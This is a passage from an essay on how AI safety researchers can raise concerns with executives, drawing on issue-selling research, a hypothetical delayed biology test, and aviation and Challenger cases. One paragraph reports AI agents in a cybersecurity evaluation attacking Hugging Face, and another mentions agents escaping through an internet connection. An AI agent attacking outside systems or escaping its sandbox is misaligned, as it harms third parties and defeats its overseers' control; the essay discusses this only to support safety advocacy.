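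They had good reasons to do so. Olson and colleagues cite earlier research that found product launches getting in the way of AI ethics workers, and other research that describes technology companies as places where "market success trumps ethics". In *How to create momentum for social change in organizations?*, Wickert and de Bakker point out that researchers who study issue selling have paid little attention to sellers whose audience is not particularly sensitive to the moral side of an issue. Someone trying to persuade such an audience may judge that a safety test protects people just as well if the company runs it for the sake of its share price.

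That is true only while the business case lasts. Suppose a nine-day delay to the release would cost the company $4 million. The researcher argues that releasing without the biology test carries a 2% chance of a scandal costing $300 million, an expected loss of $6 million. On these figures, the company should wait. Then a rival announces a launch for the same week, and the cost of the delay rises to $15 million. By the researcher's argument, the company should now skip the test, although the model is as dangerous as before and the company's promise still stands.

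A reputational argument also depends on outsiders finding out about the problem. It is weakest when the company uses a model only internally, a situation in which some safety frameworks also have gaps.

Experiments suggest that a business frame can displace a sense of duty. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked people to act as executives in an industry that had agreed to limit its emissions. When there was a weak penalty for breaking the agreement, people were more likely to see the choice as a business decision and less likely to keep to the agreement than when there was no penalty. In a field experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped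 the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price and continued to see lateness as something they could buy.

Both experiments bear on whether to mention California's fine, which is small for a large company, though neither involved a safety researcher talking to an executive. An executive who hears the figure may treat it as the price of skipping the test. The late-test memo mentions the transparency report and leaves out the fine, which is probably the better choice.

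Offering every available reason is also risky. Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012), in *Mixed Reasons, Missed Givings*, found that requests for donations did worse when they combined selfish and unselfish reasons for giving than when they used one kind. The mixture made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. A request to an executive differs from a charity appeal, and an executive will expect to hear about costs. Still, the finding is a reason to make the commitment the main argument and limit the commercial consequences to the facts needed for the decision. If the executive asks how a failure would affect the company's reputation, the researcher can answer. With the commitment as the main argument, the written record will show that the company ran the test because it had promised to, and the next researcher will need that precedent when the commercial argument is weaker.

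### Threat or opportunity

Ashford and Detert advise presenting an issue "as a positive opportunity, not a response to a threat". This is the least suitable of their tactics for safety concerns, and the older research behind the distinction between opportunities and threats doesn't fully support their advice.

Dutton and Susan Jackson set out that distinction in *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987). They defined an opportunity as a positive situation in which gain is likely and leaders have a fair amount of control, and a threat as a negative situation in which loss is likely and leaders have little control. They argued that the label affects what leaders do next. They expected leaders to involve more people in resolving an issue when they see it as an opportunity, and to make larger changes inside the organisation when they see it as a threat. In a 1988 follow-up, they found that managers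 were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity.

The main argument against threat framing is that organisations make poor decisions when they feel threatened. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates control at the top and falls back on familiar routines, a pattern they called "threat rigidity". An executive who reads that the model may be catastrophically dangerous could restrict the discussion to three people who don't understand the test.

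Clark Gilbert found a more mixed effect in a 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media. When managers saw digital media as a threat, they committed money to it that they had previously withheld. They also became more rigid about how they used the money, and tended to reproduce the printed newspaper online. Gilbert studied a small number of cases in one industry, so this is suggestive at best. But the late test needs an evaluator and nine days, not a new kind of business, so leaders' willingness to commit resources matters more than their rigidity. The rigidity would matter more if the request were to rethink how the company trains its models.

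Managers can succeed when they present an issue as a risk. In interviews by Vacquier and colleagues, a marketing manager at a canned-seafood company described proposing a platform to monitor the company's reputation and protect it from scandals, and a head of nutrition at a pig-breeding company described proposing changes to how a Russian subsidiary made its feed. The study classified both issues as risks, and both managers reported success. Vacquier and colleagues also found that sellers turned scattered conversations into a convincing case by connecting the issue to other people's interests, framing it strategically and illustrating it. For the late test, an illustration might be one answer from the automated tests that the biologists found worrying, with any dangerous detail removed.

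Another drawback of presenting a safety concern as an opportunity is that a company can decline an opportunity without breaking any promise. If the memo described the biology test as a chance to lead the industry in evaluation, the executive could reasonably postpone the test until next quarter.

Besides the size of the danger, the researcher has to decide whether to frame outcomes as gains or losses. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. In the other version, the same certain option was described as "400 people will die", and only 22% chose it. Both programmes save 200 people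 on average in either version. Describing the outcome as a loss made people prefer the gamble, and later replications have found the same effect, though a smaller one.

The late-test decision has a similar structure. Moving the release to 12 May means a sure loss of nine days, while releasing on 3 May without the test is a gamble that will probably turn out fine. If the memo emphasizes that loss, the executive may be more inclined to gamble. The researcher could instead describe 12 May as the first date on which the company can release with its approved test plan complete. Both descriptions are accurate. The experiment concerned imaginary epidemics, so the researcher shouldn't expect much from this change of wording, but it takes no extra work.

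For the late test, it seems best to state the danger plainly and propose an action that is clearly within the executive's control. Dutton and Jackson include lack of control in their definition of a threat. Dutton and Ashford proposed in 1993 that an issue draws more attention when it is framed as something top management can resolve. Following "The automated tests did not rule out the capability" with "Moving one evaluator on Thursday would let us find out before release" gives the executive a way to act on the worry.

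### Whether to wait for a solution

Suggesting a solution makes a concern easier to act on. It also shows that the speaker has thought about what a fix would require, and it may keep them from seeming like a complainer.

In three laboratory studies published in 2012, Steven Whiting and colleagues asked people to rate the performance of an employee who spoke up. They varied whether the employee recommended a solution, whether the message was positive or negative, the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, the timing, and the organisation's norms. At least one feature each of the message, the speaker and the setting affected the ratings. Most of the effects arose because the speaker came across as more constructive, more likeable or better intentioned. These studies measured what people thought of the speaker, so they show how to avoid harming one's reputation more directly than how to persuade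 leaders to run a test.

The advice to bring a solution becomes harmful when a manager turns it into a rule. Sabina Nawaz, an executive coach, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that telling staff to bring solutions instead of problems can hide problems until they become crises. Her argument is based on coaching experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits Detert and Edmondson's finding that many employees already believe they should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution. A manager who repeats that rule confirms the belief, and people with an early, half-formed worry are the most likely to follow it. Even Dutton and Ashford, who expected people to sell an issue more readily when they had a solution, noted that including one might not always be best.

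The first person to notice an AI safety problem often cannot solve it. A researcher may find that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, but not know how to build a test it wouldn't recognise. Someone else in the company might know how, but won't hear about the problem if the researcher waits for a solution before raising it.

Waiting until there is a neat solution can also cause delays. If the researcher in the late-test case spends the week designing a shorter test, the evaluators miss their Thursday start and the release slips. It is better to report the problem on the first day, with whatever options are already clear. If there are none, the researcher can send a short message: "The automated tests did not rule out the capability, and I don't yet know what would. Who else should look at this today?" The question gives the recipient a next step even though the researcher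 has no answer.

It helps to present the problem separately from any proposed solution. Otherwise, an executive who dislikes the solution may feel that rejecting it settles the matter. The late-test memo describes the missing test before it offers the two options, so an executive who refuses to move the second evaluator still has to decide what to do about the test. The researcher should also be ready for a third option they hadn't thought of, such as hiring a qualified outside evaluator for three weeks.

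### Anger

Ashford and Detert advise controlling passion so that it doesn't become anger, even though a person who has found a serious danger and watched others ignore it has good reason to be angry. In a related article, *Your Boss Won’t Say Yes If Emotions Are Running High*, Detert and Ashford (2014) warn that decision-makers may balk at a seller who seems too emotional, and that leaders may become defensive if the proposal would change something they have done themselves.

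Experiments on negotiation support the advice for people who have less power than their audience. Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2006) found that negotiators with little power conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, while an opponent's anger had little effect on powerful negotiators. A researcher who gets angry with an executive is therefore unlikely to win concessions by doing so.

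Anger can also affect how people see the speaker. In three experiments, Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann (2008) found that people gave lower status to an angry professional woman than to an angry professional man. They tended to attribute her anger to her character and his to the situation. The status difference disappeared when the speaker gave an outside cause for the anger. Participants were judging strangers from short recordings or descriptions, whereas a manager who has worked with someone for years knows more about them.

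People raising a concern don't necessarily have to hide all feeling. Elizabeth Wolf and colleagues (2016) found that people who became visibly distressed at work seemed more competent when they attributed it to passion rather than to being emotional. If a researcher's voice shakes in a meeting about the late test, saying "I care a lot about getting this right before we release" is probably better than apologizing.

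This is easier in writing, because the researcher can revise the message before sending it. A first draft of the late-test memo might have read, "You approved this test in February and have done nothing about it since." The final version says "the test plan you approved on 12 February" and then gives the dates. It still mentions the approval, which commits the executive to the test, but leaves out the accusation, which the executive could have spent the whole reply disputing.

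## Choosing the moment and gathering allies

The request in the late-test memo would have been easier to grant in February, though the model was no less dangerous then. When the executive approved the test plan on 12 February, reserving two evaluators for April would have meant putting two names in a calendar. By 5 April one of them had other work, and the same request meant taking that person away from a manager who was relying on them.

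### Before the plan is fixed

A company tends to decide who will do the work, then set a release date, then tell customers and the press. Each decision gives somebody a reason to resist a change. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case announces the 3 May release in the last week of April.

| When the researcher asks | What the company has fixed by then | What it takes to run the test |
|---|---|---|
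| Mid-February | The test plan | Two names in the April calendar |
| 5 April | Staffing and the internal release date | One evaluator leaves the image model, whose evaluation slips by about three weeks |
| 28 April | The public release date as well | Both evaluators start on 29 April, and the company publicly delays the release to 24 May |

Commitment can also change how people treat bad news. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing money between a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it was doing badly gave it more money than students who had inherited somebody else's choice. The money was imaginary, but an executive who has personally promised the board a date may also find reasons to keep to it, so it is better to raise the concern before the executive makes that promise.

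The biology test must start by Thursday 8 April to finish before the release. But if it finds the dangerous capability, engineers will need time to respond, say ten working days to add a safeguard and check that it works. To leave that time, the test has to start by Thursday 25 March. If it starts between those dates, the company can still get the result before 3 May but can't act on a bad one without delaying the release.

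By 5 April the researcher has missed the March date. If the test starts on 8 April, the reviewers could reach an alarming conclusion on a Friday afternoon with the launch set for Monday. The researcher should therefore ask the executive, before the test begins, to agree in writing which result would postpone the release. People find it easier to agree on a threshold before they know the result.

A researcher can also raise a concern too early. Before the company has trained a model, the researcher can say little about what it will do, and a busy executive will reasonably put the matter off. At that stage, it makes more sense to ask the executive to reserve staff and computing time than to judge the danger.

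Connie Gersick's research on project teams suggests that the midpoint of a project is another good moment. Her 1988 study followed eight teams with deadlines ranging from about a week to six months. Each team settled on an approach almost immediately, kept to it until about halfway through its time, and then reconsidered and changed course. The sample is small, and none of the teams was releasing an AI model, but the midpoint is easy to find and try. Between 12 February and 3 May it falls on 24 March, one day before the last useful start date for the biology test.

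Ashford and Detert advise sellers to wait for the right moment. This is sensible if the moment has a date, such as a planning meeting next Tuesday, but someone who dreads the conversation can always find a reason to put it off. A researcher who is waiting should be able to say what they are waiting for, and check that it will come while the company can still act.

### After an incident

Leaders pay far more attention to a risk just after something has gone wrong. In a 1984 book about how issues reach the US government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon called such periods "policy windows". They tend to be short, and people who already have a proposal worked out are better placed to use them. A safety team can prepare for one by keeping a short, current request on file, with the cost and the responsible person filled in.

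An incident at one company can give employees at another a chance to raise safety concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the incident as one of two reasons he decided that AI development had to slow down. He acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and it could look like one company's failure, but he argued that every frontier company should act as if the same thing had happened to it. A researcher could ask their own executives, "Which of our controls would have stopped this, and when did we last test them?"

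The same attention can distort the response. In hindsight experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know did. After an incident, reasonable decisions can therefore look careless, and the people who made them have a motive to say less. "I warned you about this in May" may be true, but it gives the listener a reason to defend their reputation. If the earlier warning matters to the investigation, the researcher can supply the dated document and let the investigators draw the conclusion.

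Haste also leads to narrow fixes, because leaders under pressure want to announce a fix, and the easiest one to announce addresses only the failure everyone has just read about. If agents escaped through an internet connection, the company may cut off internet access and consider the matter closed without examining why the agents tried to escape.

Tying an unrelated concern to the incident is also risky, because an executive who notices will trust the researcher less. The late biology test has nothing to do with agents attacking a website. But if the investigation found that the company had skipped a planned check, the researcher could honestly make a narrower point: "We have another approved test that nobody has started."

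### Trying again

Most concerns don't succeed at the first attempt. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time*, Howard-Grenville's six-year study of environmental issue sellers at a manufacturer, offers an explanation of how later attempts can do better. Howard-Grenville calls the process "resourcing". Sellers' moves get attention and action when they fit the recipients' schemas, the assumptions people use to recognise an issue as important and as theirs to deal with. Sellers learn these assumptions partly from attempts that fail.

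Release managers at an AI company might treat items on the launch checklist as work that has to be done, but memos as opinion. A researcher whose memo about a biology test fails could learn this and ask for the test to be added to the checklist. The failed memo may also leave the researcher with something useful for the next attempt, such as an estimate that proved accurate or a contact on the release team.

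Repeating the same request to the same person quickly becomes less useful. To take another example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that an executive is receptive. A receptive executive is often distracted and agrees to any one request half the time, while an unreceptive executive never agrees. The first attempt then has a 15% chance of success. Each refusal makes it more likely that the executive is unreceptive, so the chance falls to about 9% on the second attempt, 5% on the third and under 3% on the fourth. However often the researcher asks, the total chance of success can't exceed 30%.

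Those figures apply when nothing changes between attempts. The next attempt differs from the last if there is a new test result or a different decision-maker, or if a colleague has raised the matter in a meeting the researcher didn't attend.

### How colleagues keep a concern alive

A leader's first "no" is often not final. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Patricia Satterstrom, Michaela Kerrissey and Julia DiBenigno (2021) observed one healthcare team with members from several professions for 31 months and followed 208 ideas that people raised with those above them. The team rejected most of these ideas at first, but it implemented 49 of the 208, nearly a quarter, after seeming to reject them, because other members remembered them and raised them again. Some ideas survived even after the person who first raised them had stopped pushing or left the team.

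In an article for managers, *How the Best Teams Keep Good Ideas Alive* (2022), Satterstrom and colleagues describe five ways team members helped ideas survive. They amplified an idea by repeating it publicly, often at a later meeting or through another channel. They developed it by asking questions that made it clearer, and legitimised it by vouching for it or pointing to places where it had worked. They exemplified it by trying it on a small scale so that others could see the result, and raised issues with it by naming its weaknesses so that the group could fix them.

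For the biology test, a colleague could exemplify the concern by running one session with the free evaluator as grader and a volunteer as operator. The session wouldn't count towards the assessment, but an executive might respond more readily to one real result than to a description of a missing test. A colleague who asks in a meeting whether the test really needs 15 days also helps, if somebody has a good answer ready.

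This is unusually strong evidence for the field because the researchers watched ideas being rejected and revived instead of asking people to remember it. But it comes from one team. The ideas that colleagues revived may also have been better than the ones they let drop, so the study can't show how much their support added. Ideas also had many chances to be revived over 31 months, but a warning about the 3 May release is no use if a colleague revives it in June.

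Sharing the work may also protect the person who spoke first. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues) says that healthcare workers whose ideas go nowhere are more likely to burn out and less likely to join later efforts at change. It also calls theory about what happens between speaking up and any eventual result "nascent", so the five tactics should not be taken as a tested method.

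Experiments support amplification, at least for its effect on reputations. Kristin Bain, Tamar Kreps, Nathan Meikle and Elizabeth Tenney defined it as publicly endorsing another person's contribution and giving that person credit. Clarifying an idea or asking the group to consider it also counts, even without praise (Niccum, 2021, *'Amplification' of other people's ideas bolsters one's own status, KU research finds*). Women on Barack Obama's White House staff inspired the research by repeating one another's points and naming who had made them, so that men couldn't claim them.

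*Peers who boost marginalized voices help others, and themselves, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes three studies. In the first, 1,188 people read a transcript of a sales meeting at a fictional insurance company, in which a speaker amplified a colleague's idea, offered another idea or stayed quiet. Readers gave both the speaker and the colleague higher status when the speaker amplified the colleague's idea. In the second, 1,501 people listened to a similar meeting in which the speakers were either high-status men or low-status women, and some speakers promoted their own earlier idea. Amplifying did better than every alternative, whatever the speakers' gender. People also judged an idea to be better when somebody had amplified it.

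The third study took place at a non-profit educational organisation with 77 employees. Its director picked 22 who she thought had less influence than they should, and the researchers trained them to amplify. Two weeks later their status had risen, while that of the other employees had not. This is the weakest of the three results. People chosen because they seem to lack influence may score higher the next time only because they were first measured at a low point, and the follow-up was short.

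None of these studies measured whether a leader acted on a warning. The meetings were about falling sales, and McClean and colleagues found that people who raise concerns don't gain the status that people with suggestions do. Still, amplification takes little effort. After the researcher has spoken, a colleague might say, "Priya's point about the start date is right, and I'd like us to settle it today." That makes the concern harder to ignore and stops everyone from assuming that somebody else will follow up. If Priya raised the matter in private, the colleague should check with her before mentioning it, because crediting her publicly also exposes her to blame.

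### One person, a few or a thousand

A researcher can bring in other people in several ways, and the choice affects both how leaders take the concern and how exposed the researcher is. Little research compares these approaches directly, so the comparison here rests largely on judgement.

| Approach | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | The executive can change course without losing face, and the researcher can correct a mistake quietly | The executive can ignore it just as quietly, and there may be no record |
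| Sponsor, a respected senior person who takes up the concern | Access, and credibility that the researcher lacks | The sponsor may soften the request, trade it for something else or lose interest |
| Small group of people with direct knowledge | Harder to dismiss as one person's worry, and harder to punish | Takes time to agree on wording, and can look like a faction |
| Mass petition | Shows how widely staff share a view, and protects individuals by numbers | The request becomes general, leaders may harden in public, and a low turnout counts against it |

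With three days to decide, the late-test researcher needs little more than a private message backed by the person who runs the test. A sponsor would help if the executive didn't know the researcher or had already refused. The researcher should then agree with the sponsor on one sentence that the sponsor must pass on, such as "both evaluators start on Thursday", because reporting "some worries about testing" gives the executive nothing to approve.

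A small group works best when each member adds something different. The biologist can explain why the automated tests aren't enough, and the release manager can confirm that 12 May is feasible. Five friends from the same team add little beyond their numbers. Telling the executive beforehand that the group is coming also helps, since people who feel ambushed tend to defend themselves.

Petitions suit questions of company policy better than staffing decisions. By April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Some employees had also resigned and the press had covered the dispute closely, so the letter may not have been decisive. But the employees had asked the company that held the contract for something it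 could do, so it was easy to see whether they got it.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The largest recent petition by AI staff was addressed to the US government rather than to company leaders. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

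The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The list soon reached 1,171, and a report the next day put it at more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). Many signatories were senior. They included Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

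Because leaders like these signed the statement, an ordinary employee at Anthropic or OpenAI took little risk in signing it too. Like other supportive voice, the statement is weak evidence of how those companies would treat a petition against their own plans.

The statement also became less precise as news of it spread. Stan stresses that the signatories asked only to make a later slowdown possible, not for anyone to pause or slow down immediately. But ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which linked the letter to the OpenAI security incident, reported that staff had urged the government to slow development.

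Critics mostly responded to the broader calls for a slowdown that AI executives made in September, not to the July text. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, while China's foreign ministry called the executives' warnings "fearmongering". John Strand, who owns a security firm, had suspected that the calls were "purely performative". He came to think it almost didn't matter whether they were sincere, because neither government would slow down unless it believed the other would too. The signatories had seen much the same problem, so they asked for international tools. But they didn't say who should build the tools or by when, so it would be hard to tell whether Washington had met their request.

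In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that they had begun work by late November. He also proposes legislation, including mandatory testing and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

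The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

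People disagree about how much the delay achieves. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland rates Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research more highly. He estimates that continuing this practice would postpone the full automation of such research by about two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland's figures measure only time gained, and the six-week delay could be worth more than three days if the 100 transferred staff use it well.

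None of this shows that the July statement caused Anthropic's actions, since much else also happened after the statement. In September, Amodei gave the accelerating pace of AI progress and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons. He linked to the statement and borrowed its title, but did not cite it as a reason. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had also resigned shortly before the September essay. Amodei had signed the statement himself, so he may have held these views before most of his staff signed anything. Better evidence of influence would be a decision that leaders reversed, with the staff's request recorded among the reasons.

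The signatories also asked a government to act, but did not ask their employers to meet any duty under a safety framework. A company could therefore endorse the full statement and still release a model without the biology test it had promised. The closest government action Amodei mentions is a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, which might help in a crisis but gives nobody a way to set the pace of development.

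John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Common knowledge means that people know others agree, and know that the others know it too. It can matter inside a company where many people are privately worried and each believes they are nearly alone. The late-test researcher can use the list of signatories to find colleagues who have already put their names to a safety concern. One of them may know the image model's manager well enough to ask for the second evaluator by Thursday.

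## Speaking plainly when the risk is urgent

If the executive hasn't answered the late-test memo by Wednesday afternoon, the researcher has no time left to find a sponsor or rework the framing. Most advice on tact comes from people who could raise their concern again the next month. Pilots and launch engineers have sometimes had only hours or seconds to speak up, and cockpit recordings and sworn testimony preserve much of what they said.

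### Crews that spoke up and still crashed

A common explanation for air accidents is that a junior pilot saw the danger and didn't dare mention it. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) tested this in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, using 172 transcripts of accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of crew conversation, marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard, and checked the next three turns to see how the others responded.

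Crew members raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed. In 82 accidents, the crew responded well to every concern. In 33, about a fifth, they repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. Crews responded less well to concerns from junior members than to those from captains. Crews that listened badly also later raised fewer hazards, although listening explained only about 4% of the variation.

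These results count against the idea that accidents happen mainly because nobody says anything. But "all but two" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single remark from anyone, including the captain, was enough for an accident to count. One crew member's "lot of birds here" qualified. A first officer could mention smoke and still hold back the opinion that the captain should land at once. Noort and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people raised about 44% of their concerns, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the earlier one is a share of concerns and theirs is a share of accidents with at least one concern.

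Because the sample contains only accidents, the study can't show how often speaking up works. Poor listening also wasn't the problem in most of these cases. Some warnings came too late, and some crews understood what was wrong but couldn't fix it, as when ice had already damaged the engines of SAS 751.

Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, studied 45 transcripts that included near misses. In 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night had lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. The crew told the controller they could see "some lights on the runway" and asked him to confirm that they could land. He answered that the runway was clear. Then a pilot on the taxiway said over the radio, "He's on the taxiway!" and the controller told the Air Canada crew to abort the landing. The crew had left the controller to work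 out what the lights meant, but the pilot told him the problem directly.

In the cases Pandolfo and colleagues studied, repeating a concern more directly sometimes worked, and so did support from a third party. They chose the cases for variety, so they can't say how often either succeeds. In 1999 a United crew got lost in fog after landing and reported that they were on a runway. The controller told them to stop talking and cleared a US Airways flight to take off. The US Airways crew refused to move until somebody had worked out where the United aircraft was. Their refusal worked because the controller's plan needed their cooperation. An evaluator who must sign off on a release is in a similar position.

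### Hints, orders and shared obligations

On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida jet crashed into the Potomac River in Washington with ice on its wings and a faulty engine reading. Before take-off the first officer had pointed out the icicles, called de-icing "a losing battle" and suggested checking the wings again. During the take-off run he said of the engine reading, "that's not right". The captain said it was, and the first officer gave way, saying "Ah, maybe it is." According to an analysis in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, the first officer never stated outright what he suspected or wanted done.

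A listener may miss the request in a hint, or mistake the speaker's politeness for doubt. In a 1988 study of crew conversations, Charlotte Linde found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect.

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, asked 157 American airline pilots to write down exactly what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake. In one scenario, the other pilot is flying towards a thunderstorm. A hint would be "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is an echo on the weather radar). A command would be "Turn 30° right." A crew obligation statement, as Fischer and Orasanu call it, falls between the two: "I think we need to deviate right about now."

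Captains mostly wrote commands, and first officers mostly wrote hints. When the risk was high, commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests, and obligation statements rose from 4% to 16% of first officers' requests, but hints were still the first officers' most common choice. Another 376 pilots from three European countries showed a similar though smaller difference between ranks. In a comparison of American men and women, the way pilots worded requests varied with rank but not with gender.

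Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 other pilots to imagine making the mistake themselves and to rate how well each kind of request would get them to correct it. Captains rated a first officer's obligation statements, preferences and hints above commands. Obligation statements were rated above commands even when the risk was high, and every kind of request was rated higher when the speaker gave a reason.

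Part of this result comes from how the study defined effectiveness. The top rating meant "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a blunt order lost points for rudeness even if it would have worked. Hints probably also did better than they would in a real cockpit. Unlike the Air Florida captain, the captains in the study had just read a description of their own mistake, so they knew what the hint was about.

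Research on ordinary managers favours directness more clearly. *Say it as it is* (Lam, Lee and Sui, 2019) compared explicit suggestions for change with questions and hints in an experiment and two field studies. A direct suggestion is easier to understand but may threaten the manager. According to a summary by the consultancy CMA, managers in the experiment were more likely to support an idea when the employee put it directly, and the employee's credibility also mattered.

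The two sets of findings can be reconciled. "We need to turn right" is direct in Lam and colleagues' sense because it says what should change, but it isn't an order. They also treat politeness as separate from directness, so a sentence can be both polite and direct, such as "Please stop the launch." On Wednesday afternoon, the late-test researcher could say, "We need both evaluators on the biology test tomorrow, because otherwise we can't finish it before 3 May." That sentence includes an obligation, an action and a reason, which are all missing from "I'm a bit worried about the testing schedule."

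### The night before Challenger

Sometimes people speak plainly and still don't change the decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes that evening using testimony from the people involved.

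On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that it would be about 26°F at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and gas had got past a seal on that flight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked colleagues to prepare a recommendation and said it should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

After the first call, at 5:45 p.m., NASA manager Judson Lovingood understood that Thiokol was recommending a delay, but Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, took it to be raising "some questions and issues" that needed looking into. Reinartz then decided not to tell the more senior managers responsible for the launch.

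On the second call, that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, explicitly recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who knew the seals best, to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but he described the cold as "away from goodness in the current data base".

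Thiokol's team left the call for what they said would be five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from the earlier cold launch, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers. Each stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch.

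Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't do that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that most of the seals didn't fail, so anyone who had proved that they all would fail would have been wrong.

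The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. Investigators later compared all 24 earlier flights for which they had data, including the undamaged ones. The O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. The comparison would have answered the objection, though it wouldn't have proved that Challenger would fail.

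In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years, disputing the popular story that managers knowingly risked lives. In her account, Thiokol's sudden recommendation not to fly therefore looked inconsistent with what it had said before, which makes Mulloy's reaction easier to understand. Someone who has approved a weak test three times and objects to the fourth may meet a similar reaction, so it helps to admit the earlier approvals and say what has changed.

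### The missing pictures of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film but couldn't see the damage. Bob Page, who chaired the group that analysed launch photographs, asked the manager Wayne Hale whether the Defense Department could photograph the wing in orbit. A NASA case study (2011) explains that the military's capabilities went far beyond NASA's and that formal procedures for requesting them already existed. Hale agreed to pursue the request.

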